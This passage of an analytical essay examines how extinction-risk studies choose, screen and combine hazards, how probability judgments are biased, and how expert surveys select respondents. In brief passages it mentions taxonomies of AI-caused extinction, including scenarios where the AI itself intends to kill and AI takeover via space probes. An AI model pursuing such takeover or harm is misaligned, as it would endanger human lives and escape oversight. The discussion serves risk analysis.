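The limited-impact rule removed tsunamis, most other natural disasters and chemical pollution. The report gives two different thresholds for this rule. Experts tentatively suggest the relatively quick death of two billion people, but elsewhere the criterion is two billion people "negatively affected", which is far easier to meet. The COVID-19 pandemic, for example, disrupted the lives of more than two billion people but killed a small fraction of that number.

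The countermeasure rule removes risks without regard to how likely they are. A gamma-ray burst is an intense flash of radiation from a distant star, and a nearby one could strip away much of the ozone layer. According to *Extinction of the human species*, exploding stars or gamma-ray bursts do this kind of damage about once every 250 to 500 million years, so the chance in any one century is between 1 in 2.5 million and 1 in 5 million. Those odds would justify ranking gamma-ray bursts near the bottom of a list, and Pamlin and Armstrong do call them extremely improbable. But their recorded reason for excluding them is that nothing useful can be done, which would apply even if nearby bursts came every 500 years.

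The rule suits the report's purpose of encouraging action. But readers would be wrong to take the twelve risks for the gravest threats to humanity, because the rule leaves out dangers that nothing can be done about.

The list also depends on what counts as a countermeasure. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a RAND study for the US government, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) found no credible way to make a supervolcanic eruption less likely. People can only issue warnings, evacuate and prepare replacement supplies. Pamlin and Armstrong kept supervolcanoes among their twelve risks because they accepted measures that reduce the harm. A rule that required prevention would have removed supervolcanoes too.

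For *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023), the UN's disaster-risk office (UNDRR) combined a literature review with expert consultations and a survey of experts. The survey covered 302 hazards from an existing UN list, and the UNDRR ended up with ten that could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe. But according to InsuranceNewsNet's *International Science Council, U.N. Office for Disaster Risk Reduction Issue Report*, a hazard could join the UN list only if measures against it were available. The compilers also left out compound hazards and underlying drivers such as climate change. The surveyed experts were therefore choosing from hazards that other people had already screened, partly for whether anything could be done about them.

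### Why AI stayed and physics experiments went

The overlap rule explains why the 2015 report lists AI separately among its twelve risks but not high-energy physics, even though physics came up in 13 of the coded sources and AI in 11. The worry about physics is that a particle collider might create a black hole or a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that could convert ordinary matter on contact.

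Pamlin and Armstrong say that these risks are "of low probability" and that they moved them into a category called "Uncertain Risks". They give the reason as "included in other challenges". None of the twelve is called "Uncertain Risks", so they presumably meant "unknown consequences".

That is an odd place for a danger with named mechanisms and published estimates. *Extinction of the human species* cites analyses of one American collider that put the probability of catastrophe between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 50 million. Low probability was also not one of the three official grounds, and the team did not apply it evenly. Willis and colleagues estimate that an asteroid about three kilometres wide strikes once every 10 million years or so, a chance of 1 in 100,000 per century. That matches the highest of the collider estimates, and asteroids kept their own item. (The two figures are only roughly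 comparable, because people might survive the asteroid.)

The judgement behind the decision was probably sound. Cosmic rays often collide at much higher energies than any accelerator can reach, without destroying anything. The dozen challenges that the 19 organisations most often worked on also included AI but not high-energy physics, although Pamlin and Armstrong don't give this as a reason.

A risk that is folded into another may disappear later if the broader item is dropped. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2022* (2023) has no chapter on unknown consequences, the item that was supposed to cover physics experiments. The chapters on nanotechnology and bad global governance are also gone. In the 2026 edition, the first three numbered risks concern Earth-system tipping points, nature in global governance, and weapons of mass destruction. A change in the table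 of contents is not evidence that researchers found nanotechnology to be safe.

### Six hazards and an act of Congress

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the US Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress on catastrophic and existential risks. For this purpose, Willis and colleagues examined six hazards in RAND's 2024 assessment: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. They describe the six as "identified in" the Act, which makes it sound as if Congress had fixed the list.

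Congress did so only in part. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* gives six kinds of threat as examples and requires the Secretary to consult experts on them. It also requires "a comprehensive list of potential catastrophic or existential threats", including very unlikely ones. Willis and colleagues describe the narrower task of identifying scenarios, including very unlikely ones, "associated with the assessed threats and hazards", so the list had to be complete only within the six kinds.

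The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency asked RAND to concentrate on these hazards, so the researchers were not solely responsible for the selection. The Secretary was also free to send Congress a longer list from another source. But the RAND team itself further narrowed the Act's sixth example, emerging technologies, to AI and synthetic biology, and covered synthetic biology in its chapter on pandemics. Nanotechnology, which was listed separately in 2015, did not get a chapter.

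The team then searched research databases by keyword, but only for the six hazards it had already chosen, so the searches could turn up new facts about supervolcanoes, for example, but not a seventh hazard. The team did not assess severe solar storms, although Switzerland includes them in its national assessment and RAND's method chapter uses them as a worked example of how to manage a risk.

A mandate also has the advantage that it can keep a risk on the list when the evidence is weak. Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence about the likelihood or consequences of AI risk, and little rigorous modelling. A strict literature filter could have dropped AI for that reason, but AI was part of the assignment, so the team had to assess it and say how weak the evidence was.

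### Lists of what could happen

*Extinction of the human species*, by Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, reviews what could kill everyone and how likely it is. It covers only causes considered plausible in the academic literature. Risks did not need to have a countermeasure to be included, so the review covers both gamma-ray bursts and physics experiments.

A new danger can pass ÓhÉigeartaigh's filter quickly. In December 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in existing life. They feared the bacteria could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review included the hazard the following year. It was eligible because the warning had been published. A review using the same rule a month before the warning would have left it out, even though the danger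 was no smaller then.

ÓhÉigeartaigh also discusses hazards he considers weak candidates. He knows of no credible work that shows a plausible way for a natural pandemic alone to cause extinction, and he thinks it premature to treat hormone-disrupting chemicals as an extinction threat. Because he includes these hazards, readers can tell that he considered them and why he ranked them low.

Critch and Tsimerman built their list of AI scenarios by sorting events according to who, if anyone, intended to kill. The intent may belong to a state, an institution, an individual or small group, or the AI itself, or the killing may be unintentional. Any event in which AI kills all or almost all humans must fall into at least one of these five categories. They illustrate each category with a story. In the unintentional one, an economy run by and for machines covers farmland with solar panels until most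 people starve. In the story about states, automated border defences escalate into a world war that human leaders cannot stop.

Critch and Tsimerman do not estimate how likely these scenarios are. Their taxonomy covers only events in which people are killed. Every such event fits a category, but one story cannot represent every case in its category, and the most likely route to extinction may resemble none of the five stories. They deliberately leave out infertility and falling birth rates because killing is more abrupt and arguably more urgent to prevent. Those could also end a species, however, and the 2015 team included the rejection of procreation among the 34 challenges it coded. Even a logically exhaustive taxonomy excludes some routes to extinction because of how it defines the events it classifies.

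How four of these lists treat the same hazards depends heavily on their rules:

| Hazard | Global Challenges Foundation, 2015 | Willis and colleagues, 2024 | *Extinction of the human species*, 2025 | UNDRR, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanic eruption | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as volcanic aerosols |
| Asteroid impact | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | As a driver of other risks, outside the ten hazards |
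| Nanotechnology | Yes | No | Briefly | No |
| Gamma-ray burst | No: no countermeasure | No | Yes | No |
| Physics experiments | Inside another item | No | Yes | No |
| Severe solar storm | Inside another item | Only as an example of method | No | No |

### How neglect sustains itself

A literature filter can keep little-studied risks from being studied. Such a risk has few published estimates of its impact, so it fails the filter and stays off the list. Funders and researchers who use the list to decide what to work on then have no reason to study it, and the next team to search the literature finds as little as the last one did. Pamlin and Armstrong say they will add risks as new scientific studies become available, but that depends on someone carrying out those studies.

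The existing literature is an uneven base for such a filter. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,437 documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk and found ten clusters of related research. AI had the most papers, followed closely by climate change. Most of the work came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and a small group of authors wrote much of it. Nuclear war had no cluster of its own, although researchers have studied it for about as long as human-caused climate change. Much of that work may use other terms, and Jehn and colleagues note that the relevant literature is far larger than their sample. But a team that searched for the same two phrases would get the same distorted picture.

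Recent events also affect which risks researchers study. The field's output dipped in 2020 while the number of papers on pandemics rose, probably because researchers had switched to COVID-19. More of the sources for the 2015 report mentioned nanotechnology than AI, but by 2023 nanotechnology was not among Sepasspour's eight most-mentioned risks.

Researchers can study a hazard heavily and still neglect its most extreme outcomes. Pamlin and Armstrong note that many studies of individual risks leave out outcomes with low probability and high impact. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites Kemp and colleagues (2022), who complain that the worst cases of climate change remain "dangerously unexplored" despite the huge literature. Counting papers would therefore suggest that researchers had covered the subject thoroughly, even though they may have said little about the outcomes that matter for extinction.

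Because of this circle, a risk's absence from a list is weak evidence that it is safe. A lack of papers is not evidence that a risk is large either, since researchers ignore many hazards because there is little reason to fear them. The circle also gives a team a reason to combine methods, since each of the other three can bring in a risk that the literature would leave out. The 2015 workshops added system collapse, the US mandate covered AI, and an empty box in a classification may prompt somebody to ask what belongs there.

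### Why studies screen at all

Most teams are small, which limits how many hazards they can study carefully. RAND assigned one to three researchers to each of its six hazards, for a total of twelve. At the same rate, the 34 challenges in the 2015 coding would have needed 68 researchers. A team could instead examine more hazards less carefully, but a shallow look is unlikely to settle whether anyone could survive a catastrophe.

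Without a severity test, a list also fills up with problems unrelated to extinction. The most extensive catalogue that Existential Crunch knows of, by Tähtinen and colleagues (2024), draws on 1,714 documents and interviews with 54 experts. Its 153 possible crises include poor access to broadband as well as uncontrolled AI.

Screening also makes comparison easier. Willis and colleagues asked the same questions about every hazard and sorted the consequences into four kinds: deaths, damage to ecosystems, instability in society, and loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. Policymakers can compare six assessments in this format but would struggle with 153, particularly if some were broad trends and others single events.

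A study also needs a way to limit speculation. The UN hazard list adopted its tests to limit what it called a "potentially infinite scope". The 34 challenges from 2015 include extraterrestrials and the possibility that the world is a simulation. No evidence is likely to settle how dangerous these are, and a team with no rule for stopping would have to include every scenario anyone could imagine.

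These are good reasons to shorten a list, but they do not justify every cut. A study of extinction can reasonably exclude a risk because its impact is limited, but not because it has no countermeasure. Merging overlapping items does no harm as long as the merged risk stays visible and somebody still estimates it. Pamlin and Armstrong did at least publish what they rejected and why, so a reader can put gamma-ray bursts back on the list or dispute the decision about physics. Such a record takes only a page or two and lets readers distinguish a risk that a team judged too small from one that it considered impossible to counter or never examined.

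## What happens to rare, combined and unnamed scenarios

When a team removes a scenario from its list, it also removes that scenario's probability from the total. The loss is trivial for any one rare scenario, but teams often remove many of them. The 2015 report from the Global Challenges Foundation dropped or merged more than twenty of its 34 initial challenges because they had limited impact, overlapped with others or lacked a countermeasure.

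### The arithmetic of omission

Suppose several scenarios could each cause extinction this century, and that they are independent, meaning that none of them makes another more or less likely. The chance that humanity avoids them all is the product of the chances of avoiding each one. The chance that at least one happens is therefore

total probability = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of scenario i and Π means multiplying across all the scenarios. If a team keeps three scenarios with a probability of 1% each, their total is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%. If it drops thirty with a probability of 0.1% each, their total is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or 2.96%. Each of the thirty was ten times less likely than anything the team kept, yet the team has left out about half the risk.

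This calculation overstates the loss if the dropped scenarios overlap. Thirty items about a virus escaping from a laboratory may be thirty descriptions of one event, in which case their combined probability could be as low as 0.1%. The combined probability can never exceed the sum, 3%, so assuming independence gives nearly the largest possible answer. Scenarios can also overlap less visibly, by depending on the same unknown. Suppose there is a 1% chance that civilisation is so fragile that each of the thirty scenarios has an independent 10% chance of ending humanity, and a 99% chance that people would survive all of them. Each scenario still has a probability of 0.1%, but their combined probability is 0.96%, about a third of the earlier figure.

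The loss is also small if the dropped scenarios are close to impossible. A nearby gamma-ray burst has a chance of at most about 1 in 2.5 million per century, and it would take about 75,000 hazards that rare to match the risk from the three the team kept. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019), who used the survival record of the genus *Homo* to put the chance of extinction from causes outside human activity below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century. If they are right, dropping every such hazard would lower a team's estimate of extinction risk this century by at most about 0.01 percentage points.

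No survival record sets a limit of this kind on the risk from new technologies. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that technologies nobody has developed yet plausibly pose the greatest direct risk of extinction. A team cannot list or screen these technologies individually, so it can only add a residual category, such as "all other causes", for everything not on the list.

### What people put under "all other problems"

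A residual category works only if people assign enough probability to it. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein tested whether people do in experiments published in 1978, which they describe in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). They used a fault tree, a branching diagram of what can go wrong, for a car that fails to start.

A group of 93 students saw the full diagram, which had six named causes (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh branch for all other problems. They estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch accounted for. Two other groups, of 29 and 26 students, saw diagrams with three of the named causes missing. The instructions told everyone that the named causes probably didn't cover all the possibilities. Anyone who allowed for the missing causes would have counted the failures due to those causes under "all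 other problems".

The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full diagram and sixteen saw a shortened one.

| Group | Causes removed | "Other" on the full diagram | "Other" needed on the short diagram | "Other" actually given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
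| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

People assigned most of the removed causes' share to the causes still shown. With three causes removed, for instance, the students' average for the battery rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics assigned "other" about half of what they should have, while the students who saw the same short diagram assigned it less than a third of what they should have. The groups of mechanics were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

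By comparing groups, these experiments show that people's answers depend on the diagram. Nobody checked the answers against garage records, so the experiments don't show which diagram gives more accurate answers.

Asking experts separately for the total probability of extinction does not solve the problem. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start for any reason. A survey with a short list of hazards might similarly lower experts' estimates of extinction from any cause.

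*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested three explanations for the shortfall. People may fail to think of the missing causes (availability), they may be unsure which category a cause belongs in (ambiguity), or they may trust that whoever drew the diagram included everything important (credibility). The study found that availability is a broad threat to estimates of this kind and that ambiguity can make the problem worse.

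Availability is an especially serious problem for extinction, which nobody can remember. Slovic and colleagues quote Robert Kates, who found in 1962 that people living on flood plains treated the worst flood they had experienced as roughly the worst that could happen. The experimenters could calculate that "other" should be 46.8% because they had the full diagram. No such diagram exists for the ways humanity could die out, so nobody can calculate how far an expert's figure for "all other causes" falls short.

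### How a longer list can inflate an estimate

The obvious remedy is to name more scenarios, but that can push estimates too high. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler set out a general account of the effect in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and

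judged probability of A rather than B = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

Replacing a broad description with a list of its parts, called unpacking, usually raises its support. Suppose "extinction from some other cause" has a support of 1 and "no extinction" has a support of 9, so the judged probability of extinction is 10%. If an interviewer replaces the first description with four named causes and "anything else", its support might rise to 3. The judged probability would then rise to 25%, although the interviewer has provided no new evidence.

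Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 physicians at Stanford University. Half of the physicians gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The rest had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Physicians with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Those with the long list gave the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined 69%, although these covered the same possibilities. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%.

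Another of their experiments resembles the way many extinction estimates are made. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of only one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying within a year of leaving, living between one and ten years, or living longer. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they added up to 164%.

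A team that asks AI researchers about AI, virologists about pandemics and climate scientists about warming uses much the same design, and adding up their answers could exaggerate the total risk. The Tel Aviv error was easy to spot because a total of 164% is impossible. Extinction risks don't have to add up to any fixed total, so a result of 16% that should have been 10% would look normal.

Unpacking can also change what people decide to do. In another experiment, 148 medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache. When the text mentioned sinusitis as one of many possible diagnoses, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also named four more serious possibilities. Policymakers may react similarly to a long list of extinction risks, whatever probability is given for each.

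How a list divides the possibilities matters as well as its length. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found in five studies that the probabilities people assign drift towards an equal share for each item on a list. They suggest that people start from equal shares and adjust too little for what they know. Knowledge of the subject reduced the drift, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

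As an example with invented numbers, suppose an expert believes that natural hazards account for 2% of all extinction risk, but the expert's answers drift a quarter of the way towards equal shares.

| Items on the list | Equal share for natural hazards | Expert's answer for natural hazards |
|---|---|---|
| One natural, seven human-made | 12.5% | 4.6% |
| One natural, one human-made | 50% | 14% |
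| Four natural, one human-made | 80% | 21.5% |

The expert's beliefs are the same in every row. The drift affects rare hazards most because they are furthest from an equal share. A yes-or-no question could be even worse, because an equal share between two answers is 50%. An expert who believed a hazard had a 0.01% chance of causing extinction, and drifted only a hundredth of the way to 50%, would report about 0.5%.

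The evidence for this drift is good, although the effect may be smaller than first appeared. *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025) reviews Ding and Feldman's replication of a related 2003 study. With 603 participants, they found support for the effect in most of the situations they tested. Seven of their eleven measurements showed a smaller effect in the same direction as the original, and two did not differ reliably from zero.

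The effect also persists when money is at stake. The Journalist's Resource describes an experiment in which people traded bets on the temperature in Münster, Germany. Prices implied a 35.4% probability of 20 to 23.9°C and a 49.6% probability of anything warmer, which add up to 85%. But the price of a single bet on 20°C or more implied a probability of 70.7%.

Unpacking does not always raise an estimate. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, report six studies in which extra detail often made an event seem less likely, especially when people already had the details in mind. They think the detail makes the event feel complicated, which people take as a sign that it is improbable. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski also report results that contradict support theory's prediction. A specialist in engineered viruses might therefore give much the same answer to a long list as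 to a short one.

So a short list of scenarios tends to understate risk, a long one can overstate it, and no length is obviously neutral. Redelmeier and colleagues advise comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail, instead of comparing one specific possibility with a vague remainder. A team could also give half its experts the short list and half the long one, and publish both results. The difference would show how much the choice of list affected the estimates, though not what the true probability is.

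### Hazards in combination

Even a long list usually treats hazards one at a time. A team asks whether nuclear war could kill everyone, concludes that it could not, and moves on to pandemics, where it may reach the same conclusion. It may never consider what a pandemic would do to people who had just survived a nuclear war. For that, it would need three factors:

probability of extinction from both = P(war) × P(pandemic after a war) × P(extinction, given both)

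Suppose the chance of a nuclear war this century is 10%. The chance of a severe pandemic is normally also 10%, but rises to 30% after a war because hospitals and vaccine factories have been destroyed. If the two together had a 1% chance of killing everyone, the chance of extinction from this combination would be 0.03%. Two panels of specialists who each judged one hazard alone could both report zero extinction risk.

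Combinations are easy to neglect because there are so many. Twelve hazards make 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, far more than any team could study in depth.

One hazard can also disable several safeguards that look independent. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together. If each system had a 1% chance of failing and the failures were independent, all five would fail together once in 10 billion times. Assuming independence can therefore greatly underestimate the risk when several things must fail at once, even though it gives nearly the highest total risk when any one of several scenarios would be enough for disaster.

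Kemp and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, argue that researchers should study climate change in this way. Warming might never kill everyone directly, but it could start wars, spread disease and leave societies less able to recover from another disaster. They propose an "integrated catastrophe assessment" that would examine climate change alongside other global dangers. *Extinction of the human species* notes that the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill both consider the direct risk of extinction from climate change very low. Their view is compatible with that of Kemp and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with indirect effects.

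Arnscheidt and colleagues (2024), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, extend the argument to hazards in general. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, they think early research concentrated on hazards and neglected amplification (how a shock grows as it spreads) and vulnerability (what makes people susceptible to harm). Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, describe a chapter on volcanoes that gives an example. A relatively weak eruption could do worldwide damage if it happened near an important manufacturing or transport hub, but a team that screened eruptions by explosive force would discard it.

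One sudden disaster makes a better story than a slow process with many causes, and Beard and Hobson argue that myths of such disasters, like the flood in the story of Noah, still influence how people think about global risk. They suggest this is why studies so often start from single hazards.

The geological record gives some support to the worry about combinations. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that interacting stresses probably made some past mass extinctions worse. For example, the asteroid that struck at the end of the Cretaceous hit an environment already strained by huge volcanic eruptions. But some of these interactions took thousands of years, so they are an uncertain guide to what might happen within a century.

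Humanity's long survival is also less reassuring when hazards can combine. Seth Baum points out that the figure of 1 in 870,000 a year leaves out how natural hazards might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation. Early humans did not depend on power grids or global food supply chains, so their survival is weak evidence of what would happen to people who do. But early humans were more vulnerable in other ways, because there were far fewer of them and they had no vaccines or stores of grain.

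Sceptics reply that killing everyone is hard even for several disasters together. ÓhÉigeartaigh, who takes combinations seriously, still calls extinction "a very high bar" for them. If each catastrophe in a series killed 90% of the remaining people, six would reduce a population of 8.2 billion to 8,200. That is still more than the few thousand people RAND's Michael Vermeer thinks could restore the species. Places that protect people from one hazard, such as remote islands, may also protect them from several others.

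The reply is strong for extinction, but it doesn't apply to the collapse of civilisation, which two or three such catastrophes might well cause. It also assumes that the survivors can feed themselves and find each other. For a study of extinction, the pairs of hazards most worth examining are those in which the second threatens the people who survive the first. For instance, isolated communities might escape a pandemic but starve if harvests failed for years and they had no one to trade with.

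Other pairs add almost nothing to the total risk. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions that a world recovering from nuclear war might be unable to divert an asteroid. He cites a chance of about 1 in 120,000 that an asteroid more than a kilometre wide will hit the Earth in the coming century. If the chance of a nuclear war in that time is 10%, the chance of both is about 1 in 1.2 million. The asteroid would also have to arrive after the war and before people had recovered.

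### When the reason for dropping a scenario is wrong

A team may drop a scenario because someone has a good argument that it is nearly impossible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that the argument is flawed:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

Here X is the catastrophe, A means the argument is sound, and ¬A means it is not. P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, is usually the only part of the formula that a risk assessment reports.

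Take the lowest of the published estimates for a disaster at an American particle collider, 1 in 50 million. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is also 1 in 1,000. Then

P(X) = (1/50,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1 in 980,000

That is about fifty times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Adding decimal places to the original analysis would make no difference, but having a second team check the reasoning might. Ord and colleagues conclude that an estimate is suspect if it is far smaller than the chance that the argument behind it is flawed.

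Experienced scientists can make serious mistakes. The designers of the hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in 1954 as Castle Bravo assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. The lithium did contribute, and the explosion reached 15 megatons, more than twice what they had predicted. Extreme confidence is also a poor sign of accuracy. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged which of two causes of death was more common. When people gave odds of at least a million to one that they were right, they were wrong about a tenth of the time.

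The weak point of the formula is P(X|¬A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. A failed proof of safety doesn't show that something is dangerous, and there is often little evidence for estimating this probability. Anyone who chooses a high enough value can make any hazard look alarming. A second, independent argument helps to limit the estimated risk. For colliders, one such argument is that cosmic-ray collisions have been harmless. If it has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, for reasons unrelated to the first argument, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 100,000. With the other numbers unchanged, the total risk falls to about 1 in 33 million.

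The formula can also lower an estimate. For example, someone might argue that a technology has a 50% chance of causing extinction. If that argument has a 40% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1% if it were, the estimate falls to about 30%.

A scenario ruled out by screening rarely has a probability of zero. If the reason for dropping it has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the scenario would then have a 1% chance of happening, it still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. Thirty such scenarios would add about 0.3 percentage points to the total risk.

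### A cutoff in numbers

The Global Challenges Foundation moved physics experiments off its 2015 list partly for being "of low probability", but did not specify how low a probability had to be. US rules on nuclear waste set a numerical cutoff. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's standard for Yucca Mountain, a proposed underground repository in Nevada, the Department of Energy must leave out of its assessments any event with less than one chance in 100 million of occurring per year. This equals one chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years, the cutoff the agency set for a repository in New Mexico. The department may leave out a more likely event only if the omission would not significantly change the results.

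In 1996 a panel of ten experts put the chance of molten rock breaking into the Yucca Mountain repository at about 1.5 in 100 million per year. This was just above the cutoff for leaving an event out of the analysis, so the US Department of Energy had to work out what would happen if molten rock did break in.

Over a century, the cutoff comes to one chance in a million. A study of extinction that adopted it would drop gamma-ray bursts, at 1 in 2.5 million or less, and keep asteroids more than a kilometre wide, at about 1 in 120,000. Readers could also calculate an upper limit on the combined probability of the scenarios it dropped, which they cannot do when a study drops whatever its authors consider improbable. For thirty scenarios, each just below the cutoff, that limit would be 0.003%.

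But a cutoff is only as reliable as the estimates compared with it. Geologists can date past eruptions near Yucca Mountain, but nobody has comparable evidence about a technology that does not exist yet. It is also hard to justify a claim that a new hazard has a probability below one in a million, because the argument for that claim may be flawed. A team can also get around the cutoff without meaning to, since dividing a hazard of 1 in 500,000 into three equally likely scenarios would put each of them below it. To prevent this, the team would have to add the probabilities of closely related scenarios before applying the cutoff.

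## Who is counted as an expert

A cutoff of one in a million is only useful if somebody can judge whether a hazard falls above or below it, and nobody is an expert on extinction as a whole. A virologist may know how easily an engineered virus would spread and how many infected people would die. People who study trade, farming and isolated communities are the ones to ask whether remote islanders would hear of the outbreak in time, turn ships away and feed themselves for several years. Estimating the probability of the whole sequence is a further skill, which most virologists and agronomists have never practised.

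People usually get better at judging probabilities by finding out how often they were wrong. A weather forecaster can check a forecast the next day, but it will take decades to find out whether humanity survived to 2100. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write that the subject has "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes", and argue that the usual kind of forecasting tournament suits it badly.

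A team choosing experts has to decide which kind of knowledge it needs most. Fouchier, who ran the disputed bird flu experiments, and Lipsitch, who studies how epidemics spread, could both be listed as experts on the subject, yet their estimates of the risk differed by a factor of about 40 million.

### How teams recruit

The quickest way to identify experts is by their credentials. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of American national security professionals, including former Under Secretaries and retired generals and admirals. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership. These people know how governments behave in a crisis, which matters a great deal for nuclear war, but their rank is not evidence that they understand machine learning.

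Publications are easier to check. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016, invites people who have published in leading AI journals and conferences. This includes researchers with no particular interest in extinction, so the sample is less likely to consist of people who already worry about it. But a good paper on image recognition is no evidence that its author can judge the risk of a catastrophe.

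Nomination can identify people whom a publication search would miss, because insiders know who has thought hard about a subject. But people tend to recommend colleagues they respect, who are often those who agree with them.

Superforecasters qualify by their forecasting record, regardless of their beliefs or field of study. However, that record comes from questions that resolved within about two years, and skill at predicting next year's election may not carry over to forecasts about 2100.

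Some organisers survey whoever attends their event, as at the Harvard event on AI risk and the 2008 Oxford conference. People who travel to a conference on global catastrophe are unlikely to be typical of their professions.

Even a complete list of specialists would overrepresent some views, because people choose their specialties. Someone sure that AI could never threaten humanity has little reason to spend a career on AI safety. Engineers who build AI may be inclined to think it is safe, since their work depends on people considering it safe. A team could fill a panel from either group and truthfully call it a panel of AI experts.

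Academics' caution about speculation can also affect survey results. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic's account of attending an AI safety event that October, contrasts academic AI researchers with people who discuss, for example, how to stop an AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. It attributes the academics' caution to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation for promising too much. According to the account, academics are still a bit more cautious, although AI can now do so much that discussing its dangers takes little speculation. Academics who dislike estimating such risks may still give low estimates in a survey or leave answers blank.

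### Who declines to answer

In 2023, AI Impacts received answers from 2,778 researchers, a response rate of 15%. (It gave different respondents different versions of some questions, which is why only 1,321 answers lie behind the 5% median for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.)

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take the survey. He declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk from AI. If many others declined for the same reason, researchers who worry about that risk would be overrepresented in the results.

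In a hypothetical example, a team invites 1,000 researchers. If they all replied, 200 would put the risk at 20% and 800 would put it at 1%.

| Worried researchers who reply | Unworried researchers who reply | Overall response | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 200 | 800 of 800 | 100% | 1% | 4.8% |
| 30 of 200 | 120 of 800 | 15% | 1% | 4.8% |
| 64 of 200 | 86 of 800 | 15% | 1% | 9.1% |
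| 90 of 200 | 60 of 800 | 15% | 20% | 12.4% |

With a 15% response rate, the survey could therefore have no bias, or its median could be twenty times too high. The worst case requires worried researchers to be six times as willing to reply as the others, which seems unlikely. If they were three times as willing, the median would stay the same but the mean would nearly double.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes efforts to reduce this kind of bias and compares the survey with a rival one by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had 53% more respondents but a response rate of only 4%. The rival survey's organisers also apparently excluded about a fifth of the completed answers. AI Impacts is not a neutral judge of its own methods, but it has a good point, because a large sample does not correct for who chose to reply.

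Responsible AI UK's rival survey, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, gave a very different impression of the profession. About 3% of researchers raised existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI, with similar proportions in universities and industry. This is compatible with the 5% median from 2023, because the 3% is a share of people and the 5% is a probability. A researcher could put the chance of AI ending humanity at 5% and still worry more about how people misuse it now. A larger group in the same survey expressed worries about controlling future advanced AI.

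Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a survey favour slowing or stopping development of the most capable ("frontier") AI systems. Someone could favour that policy without expecting extinction. How well the result represents the profession's opinion also depends on the response rate. If 15% of those invited had replied, a bare majority of respondents would be about 8% of the people invited, and at a 4% response rate it would be about 2%.

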